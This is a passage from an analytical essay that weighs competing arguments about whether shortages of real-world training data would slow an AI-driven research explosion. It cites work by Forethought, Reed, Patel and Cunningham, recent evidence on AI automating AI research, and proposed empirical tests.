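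Forethought is less confident about the first phase. It thinks that if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training tasks for most parts of AI research, which could delay automation significantly. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the length of the explosion once it began, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion's end.

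### Reed: nobody has recorded the practice

Reed (2026) disputed that last step four months earlier in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed thinks that an AI improving itself in a closed data centre would keep improving at its tests while learning little about how to run a company or cure a disease.

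Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. Programming is unusual because code is text, and programmers have put an enormous amount of it online. For most other work, the internet holds advice and commentary but no record of the steps. As he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning a round of investment in a young company. Building a model that can learn from fewer examples doesn't help when there are no examples to learn from.

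He compares this with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The comparison is fair to language models but leaves out why AlphaZero succeeded. The rules of chess let it generate and grade its own games, so it needed neither commentary nor human games. The harder problem is that most jobs have no such rules.

Reed expects simulation to fail because automated researchers can't tell whether they are improving at a task they don't yet understand, and because some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product, perhaps not even the customers themselves, so a simulator can only guess. He compares this to a twelve-hour board game for which he spends weeks preparing strategies, most of which stop being useful within minutes of playing real opponents.

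Reed also rejects the idea that researchers could perfect a learning method in isolation and release it later. He argues that they would need a realistic variety of problems to find out which method was best. He therefore expects progress outside programming to depend on companies using AI in real work and sharing the results. He admits that his claim about what data the companies hold is partly a guess.

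Reed and Forethought disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both expect AI to need real-world data after the research phase. Forethought thinks a few months of recordings would be enough and that companies would agree to make them, whereas Reed expects AI to be used in one industry after another, slowly and expensively.

### Patel: progress has come from more data

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that developers have improved models mostly by adding more and better data, and that there is little sign of models learning more from each example. He treats reinforcement learning as a way to use computing power to find good examples. It works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so developers first need demonstrations from experts, by his account at least hundreds for each skill.

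Patel estimates that a person has heard or read about 200 million words by adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The difference is somewhere between 50,000-fold and a million-fold. He argues that evolution can't have supplied the missing training directly, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes. An educated adult also doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language.

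Making models bigger would help only a little. The Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on training efficiency, fitted a model's prediction error with the formula

E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the study estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data, the size term is b/a, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error, which allows the developer to cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far short of the human advantage.

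The calculation applies to one kind of model with one training method, so it doesn't rule out the new methods that Forethought expects. Patel leaves open whether automated researchers could find them. He also points out that a developer can recover the cost of wasteful learning, because it trains a model once and then sells the model's skills in billions of sessions.

His evidence from competition between companies is weaker. When he wrote, models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. He infers from this short lag that data must matter most, arguing that rivals can copy data by distillation but can't copy training tricks. But rivals can also learn training tricks by reading published research and hiring each other's staff, so the short lag could come from copying either one.

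### Cunningham: judgement and the world

Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, separates domains by what the model is trained on. A model trained on human judgement can spread what experts know but seldom goes beyond it. A model trained on real-world results, such as how fast a program runs, can discover things no expert knows. A later example is the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, where a proof checker took the place of real-world results.

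He gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models rewrite programs to make them perform better. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model it was built on. Using more computing power on such a problem can keep improving the result, whereas asking a chatbot the same factual question a thousand times adds almost nothing to the first answer.

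According to Cunningham, whether thinking can replace new data depends on how simple the underlying pattern is. Astronomers can predict a planet's position for centuries from a modest number of observations, because its path follows from a few quantities and a law, but no amount of thought will reveal a stranger's phone number. Forethought's optimism is most justified for problems like predicting the planet's path, while Reed's examples, such as customers' reactions, are closer to the phone number. Cunningham also notes that many problems have turned out to be simpler than they looked.

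### How far skills and methods carry over

Everyone in this dispute accepts that trained models transfer poorly, and the grader experiments mostly support this. How well a grader transfers also depends on the kind of judgement it makes, since Meta's mask checker transferred to new kinds of image much better than its completeness checker did.

Reed also sees evidence against transfer in how developers buy training tasks. He cites Mechanize, a supplier, which describes one engineer spending a week building an environment to correct one weakness in a leading model. Companies would presumably not pay for this if training on a few skills reliably improved the rest. But fixing a known weakness directly may also be cheaper than waiting for a general improvement, so the practice doesn't prove that transfer is absent.

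The evidence for transferable learning methods is better, though the best examples had favourable conditions. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and every game had exact rules and allowed unlimited practice. The transformer moved from text to robotics, but robots still needed a great many human demonstrations. In both cases the method transferred, but it still needed data and a grader. A much more efficient method would need less data, but there would still have to be some way to check whether the system had learned the job correctly.

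### How much data a new skill needs

There are signs that data needs can fall. The Toyota Research Institute's robots, for example, needed much less data for a new task once their model had learned others. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) found that newer algorithms needed far fewer attempts to reach a given score in video games and simulated control tasks. Dorner also warns that where attempts are easy to run, better results may come only from running more of them. That is a risk for any learning method that researchers develop entirely inside a data centre.

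For language models, the evidence is unclear. Forethought and Reed both suspect that much of the progress researchers have attributed to better algorithms came from better data. This matters a great deal to Forethought's forecast, which extends the past rate of software progress into a period when human experts can no longer improve the data. The essay acknowledges that forecasts may have been too aggressive for this reason, but notes that data in many areas is already close to the best human level and progress has not obviously slowed.

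Rising spending on experts doesn't settle the question, because developers keep adding new skills. Total spending could grow even if each skill needed less data than before.

### Judging success from inside the laboratory

AI companies can judge AI research more easily than most other work because they can train a model with a new method and test it. Forethought relies on this when it says that companies have full access to the setting where they need the research skill. Test scores can still mislead, since maintainers sometimes reject code that passes its tests.

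A loop is harder to start in experimental science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), reports that about 41% of 637 scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and about 25% had a shrinking one. AI seems to be producing ideas faster than people can test them, which supports Reed's view that contact with the world will limit progress in such fields. The backlog might still shrink if models became better at choosing which hypotheses to test.

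### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forethought's forecast also requires AI to take over AI research. Google DeepMind's public statements about this are mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) describes a company report that found no significant speed-up in the company's progress. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate.

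The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) says he made the comments to the *Financial Times* and linked self-improvement to the faster pace of releases.

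Both accounts can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI help might be keeping the rate steady. Releasing models more often also doesn't mean that capability is rising faster. The October report is still the stronger evidence on acceleration because it rests on a measurement over time. Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success in an interview and gave no comparable figure in either news report.

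Results from OpenAI are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

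Epoch AI tested something closer to what Forethought's argument depends on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. The result covers only one invention, and the researchers call it early. But learning more from one's own mistakes is the sort of advance that would reduce the need for data, and the models were well short of it in October 2026.

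### Results that would change the argument

Reed should change his mind if a model learned several unfamiliar jobs to a professional standard from simulation and a few dozen recorded cases each, then succeeded with real customers on the first attempt. Outsiders would have to choose the jobs, since a developer could pick ones that suit its model. Negotiating supply contracts would be a good candidate because the other side reacts to what the model does.

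Forethought's position would be much weaker if automated researchers found a method that learned efficiently on many digital tasks but still needed as much data as before in hospitals or factories. It would also weaken if better data became harder to produce at every step above the human level, because its case for acceleration assumes a roughly constant handicap.

Patel's claim about the past is the easiest to test. A developer could train models of the same size on the same frozen dataset, with the same amount of compute, using methods from 2023 and 2026. If the newer methods needed only a hundredth as much data to reach the same performance, Patel would have underestimated the progress in learning. If they needed half as much, he would be largely right, and Forethought would have a weaker trend to extrapolate.

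Researchers would need to test Cunningham's distinction separately in each field. They could stop adding new observations, give a model more computing time for reasoning, and see whether its predictions about later experiments kept improving. In drug discovery, the result might vary by disease.

Google DeepMind could settle the disagreement between its statements more directly by giving matched research projects to teams with and without AI agents, with the same computing budget for each team. A steadily rising index can't show how fast it would have risen without help from AI.
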